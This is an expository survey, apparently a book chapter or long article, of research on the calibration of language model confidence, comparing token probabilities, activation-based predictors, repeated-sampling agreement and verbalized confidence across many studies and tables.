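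Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic got much better results with larger models, which had up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tested the models on questions with lettered options from BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and from several other sets, including the exam questions of MMLU. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract popular misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples. The researchers would not have expected good calibration without visible options, because the same answer can then be worded in several ways.

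Their results for P(True) were more mixed. Without solved examples, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, calibration was reasonable, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the rest. The examples mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC, so they seem to have corrected the scale of the scores more than how they ranked the answers. The models were also worse at judging their own answers than options written by people, probably because a model assigns high probability to its own mistakes.

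These were pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers turn such models into assistants through post-training, often by rewarding answers that people prefer, which is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU. The pretrained model's probabilities for the four options closely matched how often each was right, but calibration was much worse after post-training.

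Calibration can also differ greatly between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), the medical exam answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

### Why post-training could cause overconfidence

The usual explanation is that the two kinds of training reward different things. Pretraining minimises the log loss, which we met as the way to fit a temperature. Suppose that a certain kind of question has the right answer in 70% of the training texts and a wrong one in the other 30%, and the model assigns a probability of q to the right answer. Its average loss is

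−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. At q = 0.99 it is 1.39, so overconfidence is costly.

Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but the first is right 70% of the time and the second 30%. The model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it gives the first answer with probability q. Its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is 0.58 at q = 0.7 and 0.70 at q = 1. A model that maximizes its average reward therefore always gives the first answer, and assigns a token probability of 1 to an answer that is right only 70% of the time.

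Nakkiran and colleagues turned the first half of this explanation into a theory. If a pretrained model assigns 70% to its leading answer on some questions but is right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from the leading answer on those questions would lower its loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The rest of the argument, which has weaker support, assumes that training finds every adjustment that is easy to learn, and that these adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

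The researchers tested this theory's predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using trivia and mathematics questions and models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the same meaning, which estimates the total probability of all wordings of that answer. Nearly all the pretrained models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and they were usually overconfident. Even pretrained models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. This fits the theory, because a model generally can't predict the result of a calculation before doing it.

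The most useful comparison is between three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The first had only pretraining. The second was also trained to imitate example answers, still using the log loss. The third was then trained further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the one that people preferred. The first two were fairly well calibrated and the third was much worse. The change in what the training rewards therefore seems to harm calibration, rather than further training in general. However, this is only one family of small models, and the third version also had the most training.

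Post-training may leave much of the information intact. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models on three sets of questions. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* describes a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. But Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can fix, and their experiment was quick and used models from 2022.

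### Reading the whole chain of reasoning

If the answer's tokens are nearly certain after a chain of reasoning, the reasoning tokens might be more informative. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* (ICML 2026) reports that single token probabilities were often close to 1 and poorly calibrated, while patterns over the whole reasoning were more reliable. The numbers come from *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026), which has a nearly identical abstract and appears to be a fuller version of the same study.

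Ma and colleagues tested five open Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of math word problems. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school problems, and GSMHard has similar problems with much larger numbers. The table shows the expected calibration error for two of the models. The "Answer tokens" column uses the plain average over the final answer, and the next two columns use everything the model wrote.

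| Model and questions | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Whole text, plain average | Whole text, length-normalized product | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.183 |

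For the larger Qwen model, the calibration error of the answer-token probabilities equals the share of wrong answers, which is 4.2% on GSM8K and 19% on GSMHard. That happens when confidence is practically 1 on every answer, right or wrong. The smaller Qwen model shows the same pattern. We would expect confidence this high when the answer repeats the conclusion of the reasoning.

Averaging token probabilities over the whole text gave a lower error than using only the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues say the same of both whole-text scores, but in their table the length-normalized product had a slightly higher error than the answer tokens in two combinations.

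The low errors on the easy questions are weak evidence that the score tracks accuracy. When a score is overconfident throughout, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding the published ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. For the smaller Llama model, accuracy was 82% on SVAMP and 26% on GSMHard, and the ECE of the plain average was 0.068 and 0.636. Both pairs add up to about 0.89, so the model's average token probability apparently hardly changed even though the questions became far harder. The same sum gives about 0.9 for the DeepSeek model on all three sets. The score therefore looks well calibrated when the model's accuracy is close to its usual token probability, just as a constant score of 0.7 looks perfect when 70% of the answers are right.

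Within one set of questions, token probabilities across the whole response do carry some information about whether the answer is right. Ma and colleagues tracked the average probability through each of the larger Llama model's responses on GSM8K. It started out the same for right and wrong answers, then tended to rise for right answers and fall for wrong ones. The length-normalized product reacts more strongly than the average to a single improbable token, and it had the lower error on GSMHard for all five models, perhaps because one doubtful step is often where a solution goes wrong. But even with the length-normalized product, the larger Llama model's Brier score on GSMHard was 0.299. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.35, the model's accuracy on that set, would have produced a better (lower) score of 0.228.

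P(True) was clearly better than the answer tokens for the two Llama models and about the same for the others. Ma and colleagues also computed P(True) by adding the true-or-false question to the end of the original response instead of starting afresh, which cut the tokens to process by 88% and matched or improved the ECE in 10 of the 15 combinations.

A more elaborate method, based on dropout, did best on the hard questions. Dropout switches off a random selection of a model's internal units. The researchers kept the written response fixed, ran the model over it several times with different units switched off, and measured how much the probabilities at the answer changed. On GSMHard, this score had the lowest error for every model, between 0.03 and 0.19. But it also had an advantage, because the researchers used 100 marked answers to help choose the dropout rate for each model and question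 set. The rate matters a great deal, since on GSM8K increasing it from 0.10 to 0.15 raised the larger Llama model's ECE from 0.16 to 0.51.

With marked answers, we can also correct the simpler scores. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never goes down, reduced the ECE of the larger Llama model's answer-token scores on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, and 50 marked answers were often enough for a large improvement. For the Qwen models, whose scores are all close to 1, this correction may do little more than replace every score with the model's overall accuracy.

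The corrections didn't always transfer between datasets. One fitted on GSM8K helped on GSMHard, but for the larger Llama model, one fitted on GSMHard raised the error on GSM8K by 0.19. That model is right 35% of the time on GSMHard and 82% of the time on GSM8K, so a correction fitted on GSMHard makes its confidence far too low on GSM8K.

*TRACE* (2026) computes a weighted sum of several features of a response and converts it into a probability. Many of the features use entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The features include the entropy early in the response, the entropy over the whole response and its trend, and the length of the answer. The method requires marked answers to fit the weights, but no extra text from the model.

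### Predictors trained on a model's internal activations

A model calculates token probabilities from intermediate numbers called activations. These may contain information, missing from the probabilities, about whether the model can answer a question. Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output to their models and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The predictor receives only the question, so it estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly, not whether a particular answer is correct.

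They trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and writing Python functions. The table gives each version's AUROC, which measures how well it separated questions that the 52-billion-parameter model mostly got right from the others.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
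| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Neither version had trained on school mathematics, so the last row is the best test of transfer. Training on more varied questions helped, but the AUROC of 0.75 was still well below the results on familiar tasks. Calibration transferred even less well. On the last-word task, the version trained on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly everything.

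A predictor like this might have learned only which questions are hard in general, and nothing about the particular model. To find out, the researchers trained a predictor for each of two models that had similar ability but had learned from different texts. Each predictor was somewhat better at predicting its own model's results than the other model's. The difference was small, so much of what the predictors learned was probably general difficulty.

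The main drawback is the need for marked answers. Ni and colleagues reduced that need with EliCal, which trains the predictor in two stages. In the first, the predictor learns to estimate how often 20 sampled answers agree with the model's most likely one. This stage uses only more text from the model, so it needs no marked answers. In the second, the predictor learns from a small set of marked answers how often the model is right. Like P(IK), EliCal gives a confidence figure before the model answers.

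They tested this on three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using more than 560,000 training questions from five sets of factual questions. With all the answers marked, the predictors did over 17% better than the best method that needs no training. With only 1,000 marked answers, EliCal reached about 98% of that level. On MMLU, which it had not trained on, it also did better than a predictor trained only on marked answers. So the method can work with few marked answers, but its first stage uses about 11 million sampled answers instead, and generating those takes little compute for a small model but much more for a large one.

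### Which models make their probabilities available?

All of these methods need token probabilities, which users of the strongest models often can't get. OpenAI's API reference lists a setting that returns the log probabilities of the tokens in a response. But a user on the company's developer forum reported, in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that those models return them only with reasoning switched off, and even then not when the user requests output in a fixed structure. Support also varies within a model generation. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported getting 20 alternatives per token from GPT-5.4, while the same request to GPT-5.4-mini failed.

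According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, users can switch off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the rule for GPT-5 still applies, GPT-6 Astra provides no token probabilities.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which describes how to use Claude through OpenAI's software, lists both settings for token probabilities as "ignored". In a developer's report, *Get logprobs at output token level*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for token probabilities, but the newer Gemini 4 may allow them.

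Anyone who runs an open model such as Llama or Qwen can record its activations and every token probability, including those in its reasoning. That is why Ma and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both used open models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer. For much larger models, mostly only the developers can currently check whether the reasoning carries the same signals.

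## Is asking one model many times like asking independent readers?

Users of the strongest models often can't get token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. The counts measure how likely that one model is to give each answer, so getting the same date in nine of ten attempts is not equivalent to nine out of ten independent readers agreeing on it.

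### What the vote share estimates

The question, the model and its settings determine the probability of every possible answer. Each attempt draws one answer according to these probabilities. The draws are independent because the model has no access to its other answers during an attempt.

If 70% of the model's attempts at the lease question end with 30 June and 30% with 31 March, the vote share for 30 June typically differs from 0.70 by about 0.14 with 10 samples, 0.05 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000. The vote share therefore converges to 0.70, the total probability of the answer over all wordings and chains of reasoning. This makes the vote share more informative than the token probability after a single chain, which was about 0.99 for either date.

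This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer to another question 90% of the time. Ten samples will then have a wrong majority 99.8% of the time, and in a thousand samples the wrong answer's share of the vote will be very close to 90%. Extra samples only make the estimate of that share more precise. If we assumed the votes came from independent readers who are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, we would calculate from a nine-to-one vote that the odds were about 370 million to one in favour of the wrong answer.

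Our formula for independent readers wrongly assumes that each vote has an 80% chance of being right on every question. Samples from one model all have the same chance of being right on a given question, and here that chance is at most 10%. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 80 of them, 90% of its attempts are right. On the other 20, only 10% are right, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. Its overall accuracy is 74%. A thousand independent readers with that accuracy would have a correct majority on practically every question, but a thousand samples from the model have one on only 80. The most common answer gets about 90% of the votes on all 100 questions, so vote share can't be used to identify the 20 wrong answers. By the Kish formula, an unlimited number of samples from this model is equivalent to only 1.9 independent readers.

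The vote share also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that changes the token probabilities before the software draws from them. The formula is the same as in temperature scaling. If two answers differ in a single token, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 raises the 0.7 to 0.89. At a temperature of zero, the model should always give the same answer, so agreement is 1 for every question.

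### When the vote share is calibrated anyway

A wrong answer with a vote share of 0.90 doesn't prove that the vote share is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model is still wrong on about one in ten such answers. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a pretrained model's vote shares to be calibrated if the model can predict, before answering, how likely it is to give each answer. They tested for this ability without reference answers, by training a small add-on to predict from the question alone how a model's final answers to school mathematics problems would be distributed. Across five pretrained Qwen2.5 models and three styles of answer, vote shares tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted the distribution well.

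When pretrained models wrote out their reasoning on these problems, their vote shares were too low, because the leading answer was almost always right but often won by a weak plurality. This resembles our crowd of 1,000 independent readers, in which a vote share of 0.70 meant near certainty. Repeated samples behave like independent readers when a model's mistakes vary randomly from one attempt to the next, but not when the model has a fixed misconception. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on harder competition problems.

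### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting is easy when the answers are letters or numbers. With free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers, which is the same wording problem that affects token probabilities. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a solution called semantic entropy:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
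3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If token probabilities aren't available, use the share of samples in each group instead.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p × ln(p), where p is the probability of a group.

Entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of these three answers is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

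If the model instead gave 0.9 to London and 0.1 to Paris, the entropy would also be 0.33. Semantic entropy removes uncertainty about wording, but, like the vote share, it measures only how much the model's answers vary.

Asking one model the same question many times can expose errors that vary between answers, but not a misconception that the model learned from its training texts and repeats every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) state this limit in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They aim to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

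The study tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, using ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). Using the share of samples in each group instead of token probabilities worked about as well, so the method can also be used with models that don't reveal their probabilities. Since the test counted every kind of error, the result suggests that many of these models' mistakes changed from sample to sample. The models are now old, and the proportion of such mistakes may differ in newer ones.

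The grouping can also go wrong. When asked when a British television company launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and measured uncertainty where there was hardly any. Entropy also isn't a probability, so it needs recalibration before anyone can read it as the chance of being right.

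### Three scores from the same samples

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared three ways to turn a set of samples into a score between 0 and 1:

- Agreement is the vote share of the leading answer.
- The entropy score is 1 − H / ln(k), where H is the entropy of the vote shares and k is the number of different answers.
- The first-versus-second score is the vote share of the leading answer minus that of the runner-up.

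They illustrate the difference with two sets of samples, each containing ten different answers. In both, the leading answer has 50% of the votes. In the first set, the runner-up has 49% and the other eight answers share the last 1%. In the second, the nine other answers have about 5.6% each. The formulas give these scores:

| Score | Near tie (50% to 49%) | Clear leader (50% to 5.6%) |
|---|---|---|
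| Agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy score | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| First versus second | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Agreement is the same for both sets, but the other two scores rank them in opposite orders. The entropy score is higher for the near tie because nearly all the votes go to two answers, even though they are split almost evenly between them. The first-versus-second score seems more sensible here for someone who wants to know whether the leading answer is right.

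In practice the choice made less difference. Lyu and colleagues tested eleven models on nine sets of reasoning questions, with 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4. The table shows Brier scores for four of the models, where lower is better. The last column shows the best score among methods that don't count repeated answers, such as P(True), stated confidence and token probability. They couldn't try all of these methods on every model.

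| Model | Agreement | Entropy score | First versus second | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |

All three scores beat the alternatives for all four models. The researchers recommend the entropy or first-versus-second score for models trained with human feedback, and plain agreement for the others. They warn that this advice is based partly on a single pair of models that differ in that training.

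They also conclude that larger models, and most models that explain their reasoning, are better calibrated, which seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' results on reasoning. This may be partly because the Brier score also depends on how often the model is right, so reasoning can improve the score just by making more answers right.

In a test with GPT-3.5-turbo, three to five samples gave far better confidence estimates than one, and the Brier score usually stopped improving after 15 to 20 samples.

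### Ding's audit

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) makes the most thorough case against trusting repeated samples. In the study, 53 people on a graduate computer science course each ran one comparison on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models: the smallest model (nano) against the middle one (mini), mini with and without written reasoning, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. They asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, which produced 265,000 samples on 394 questions from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options) and AIME (competition mathematics with whole-number answers from 0 to 999).

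For each of twelve combinations of model, prompt style and question set, Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. It was always positive but modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows the GPQA results for four of these combinations. High agreement means at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer.

| Model | Majority right | Questions with high agreement | Majority wrong at high agreement | Correlation |
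|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

The full GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed most often, yet 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%). Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so selecting the high-agreement ones barely helped. The other figures in the table imply that about 65% of its remaining answers were wrong. The gap was much larger for mini without reasoning, with 36% wrong at high agreement and about 68% otherwise.

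Many of GPT-4.1's errors recurred when different people asked the question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every runner who tried the question got a wrong answer with high agreement. This suggests that many of these errors come from the model and not from one person's prompt. The evidence is weaker than the 28% figure implies, because an average of only 2.5 runners tried each question, and Ding notes that a few questions may have a wrong reference answer.

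The runners wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. So Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini using fixed versions and a single prompt, with 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (0.89 against 0.82 on average), although both models were right 48% of the time. The differences in correlation and calibration were in the same direction as before, but were too small to be reliable with so few questions.

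These results apply most directly to models that answer hard multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. Written reasoning cut GPT-4.1 mini's error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28% when the same runners tried both prompts, but Ding didn't test it on the full GPT-4.1. The models date from 2025, and none in the main study had been trained to reason. We shouldn't expect the 48% to hold for current models, though it shows how weak a signal agreement can be.

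### What happens when the question changes slightly

Samples can agree for reasons unrelated to the answer's content. Ding tested this by asking 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, 50 times each. If a model chooses an answer for its content, its majority answer should stay the same when the letters change. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose D about 15% of the time instead of 25%, whatever option it stood for.

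Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after the reordering, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. A bias against D can't easily explain these drops, because each letter was the right answer to 12 of the 48 questions in the original order. Some of the decline may be chance, since the margins of error overlap. The more important finding is that a model can choose the same letter 50 times in a row and still choose a different answer when the options move. Anyone sampling a multiple-choice question repeatedly could shuffle the options each time, so that a preference for a position would appear as disagreement.

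Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "self-consistency" in a wider sense that would include this test. They want models to give matching answers to related inputs, such as a question in two wordings, or with and without the user's opinion. Repeating one version of a question can't show whether another version would change the answer. Pres and colleagues propose training models to be consistent in this way, but they would generally combine it with training on correct answers to prevent trivial solutions, such as replying "yes" to everything, which would be perfectly consistent.

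### The comparison with other signals, and the Claude models

Ding also compared agreement with two other signals on 50 GPQA questions, using mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for self-reported confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Self-reported confidence had the best risk-coverage result, but the software could read the model's ratings for only 39 of the questions, and those may have been easier. The differences were well within the margins of error, so this test doesn't show which signal is best. On 50 AIME questions, all the signals were weak, and the software could read self-reported ratings for only three.

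In a second follow-up, three of Anthropic's Claude models were each asked the same 48 GPQA questions ten times. The follow-up also measured how often they chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on the 46 questions for which Ding had results from both companies' models. The expected numbers in the table allow for each model's preference for certain answer letters.

| Model | Majority wrong at high agreement | Wrong together with GPT-4.1 | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
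|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Opus was the most consistent of the three, with high agreement on 88% of the questions, but its majority answer was right on only 58%, compared with 63% for Sonnet. Ding sees the same pattern in the GPT-4.1 family, where the most consistent model was the most overconfident. However, the difference in accuracy is only about two questions out of 48, so there is little reason to think Opus was really less accurate. There is somewhat better evidence that its high agreement was less trustworthy than Sonnet's, but it comes from the same small set of questions.

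The overlap in wrong answers is clearer for Haiku and Sonnet than for Opus, where chance could explain it. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, each model's repeated answers usually agreed fairly well, so asking each model many times and comparing the two wouldn't have exposed these errors. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. On one of the six, they all chose D and the reference answer was B, which may be a mistake in the reference answers.

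### Where agreement works well

Other studies have found a much stronger signal. In an early one, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question 100 times and compared the most frequent answer's share of the responses with how often such answers were right. Accuracy rose with the share for every model tested. For o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the two were roughly equal, so the share could be used as a probability without correction. The smaller models were less well calibrated.

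The format of the questions may explain part of the contrast with Ding's results. SimpleQA asks for things like names and dates without giving options. A model that doesn't know a date can guess a different one each time, so its answers disagree. With four options, as on GPQA, its guesses can easily land on the same one. Ding's data fit this explanation. In all six pairs of results, the correlation between agreement and correctness was higher on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, than on GPQA. But the two sets differ in other ways that could also explain the gap.

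Sampling also helps when questions are ambiguous. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions (2023)* reports that how often a model repeated an answer and the answer's token likelihood both worked fairly well as confidence scores on clear questions, and that sampling tended to improve calibration more on ambiguous ones.

Newer tests on reasoning models are mostly encouraging. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge. They took one answer per question and measured the share of 100 further samples that matched it. Averaged over 36 combinations of model and question set, this share had an AUROC of 0.836 and an ECE of 0.090. It was much better calibrated on mathematics (ECE 0.037) than on the other questions (ECE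 0.144). Changing the sampling temperature between 0.5 and 0.9 made no significant difference to their method.

With fewer samples the signal is weaker. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* gives the average AUROC of agreement for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks:

| Subject | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
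| Science and engineering | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

On law questions, agreement reached only 0.67 even with eight samples. The same researchers found that, for one of the models, agreement was a weaker signal with long reasoning than with short reasoning when the total number of tokens was the same. Each long attempt uses more tokens, so the same token budget allows fewer attempts. Long reasoning may also resolve some of the uncertainty that would otherwise appear as disagreement between attempts.

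Two methods reduce the number of samples needed. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples on average, with no loss of accuracy. Zollo and colleagues' method needs only one answer per question after setup. To set it up, they collect two answers to each of several hundred questions and record whether the two match. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but if the model repeats its answer on 80% of questions of a certain kind, its average vote share on them must be about 0.80. The method learns to predict this share from a single response.

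This kept the ECE low, at 0.083, but the AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.685, so this version is much worse at identifying wrong answers. It needs no reference answers, so it can't correct a model that keeps repeating the same mistake. Zollo and colleagues guarantee only that its estimate will approach the model's agreement with itself as the number of questions grows.

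## Can a model's own statement of confidence be trusted?

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is often the available method that takes the least computation. It needs only one reply, while repeated sampling needs several, and it works even if the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities. The stated number tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, though not in every model. On hard questions it is usually much too high to use as a probability.

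### Ways of asking

Researchers mostly ask in one of four ways:

- The prompt asks for an answer and a number together. In *ConfidenceBench*, a test by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), the model picks one of four options and gives a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess.
- A second message asks for a rating after the model has answered. It can also ask how likely the answer is to be wrong, and we then subtract the reply from 100%.
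- The prompt asks for words such as "likely", or for a choice between low, medium and high. Someone then has to decide what probability each word stands for.
- The prompt asks for several candidate answers with a probability for each, such as 80% for 30 June, 15% for 31 March and 5% for 30 September.

A confidence rating that the model gives after answering resembles P(True), but we use the number the model writes instead of the probability of the word "True". When the model rates a list of candidates, the figures usually add up to 100%, but this is weak evidence that they are reliable, because a model that sees all the candidates can make the figures add up by simple arithmetic (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*).

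A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each rate 99 of their own answers under three equivalent prompts. Changing the prompt moved the rating by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a confidence cutoff of 80%.

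### A stated number is generated text

When a model writes "95%", it samples those characters in the same way as the rest of its reply. Suppose a model answers "30 June", to which it assigned a probability of 0.84, and then states its confidence. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to writing "95%", 0.3 to "90%" and 0.1 to "80%". The 0.6 is the chance that the model writes "95%", not its confidence in the date. Neither the 0.6 nor the stated 95% has to match the 0.84, and another attempt might produce "80%" for the same answer.

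*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it. That may explain why models so often report high, round numbers. Training or a good prompt can still make these numbers informative about whether the answer is right.

A model's internal activations can also contain information about whether an answer is correct that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and almost 98% of its confidence ratings were at the top of the scale. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations reached 0.805 on the same questions.

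### Early results

In 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words, and *Not One Belief* (2026) credits them with showing that such statements can be calibrated. A year later, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that asking chat models for their confidence, without any special training, could give better-calibrated figures than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

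Miao Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2024 after comparing many ways of asking models how confident they are. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary, they found that models were systematically overconfident, that the prompt had large effects and that no method was best everywhere. They also found that more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

Tian's and Xiong's findings are compatible. Post-training often makes token probabilities badly overconfident, so a stated figure can be more accurate than they are and still be too high. If a model is right 70% of the time, a stated confidence of 85% is closer than a token probability of 99%, but still 15 points too high.

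### Small models on hard questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the main results on confidence, they gave five of these models 500 questions from each of five datasets, under five versions of the prompt, and asked for a probability in a follow-up message. The hardest dataset was MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. We estimated the average confidence in the last column by adding the ECE to the accuracy, as we did for token probabilities.

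| Model | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | ECE of stated confidence | Approximate average stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.783 | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.673 | 93% |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.608 | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.625 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.707 | 98% |

On hard questions, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal didn't reverse the result for any model. On the four easier datasets, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse. Models may simply tend to state roughly 90% whatever the question, which could produce both results because 90% is far too high for hard questions and about right for easy ones.

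With one version of the prompt, the software could extract a confidence figure from fewer than 5% of Mistral's replies on three of the five datasets. This was mostly a problem with one model and one wording. With three other versions, Mistral gave a readable figure at least 80% of the time in 12 of 15 combinations of prompt and dataset. Anyone who relies on stated confidence should check how many replies contain a usable figure under their own prompt, because an average over several prompts can hide a near-total failure under one of them.

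*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), found the same pattern in small models that reason before answering. The researchers collected ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

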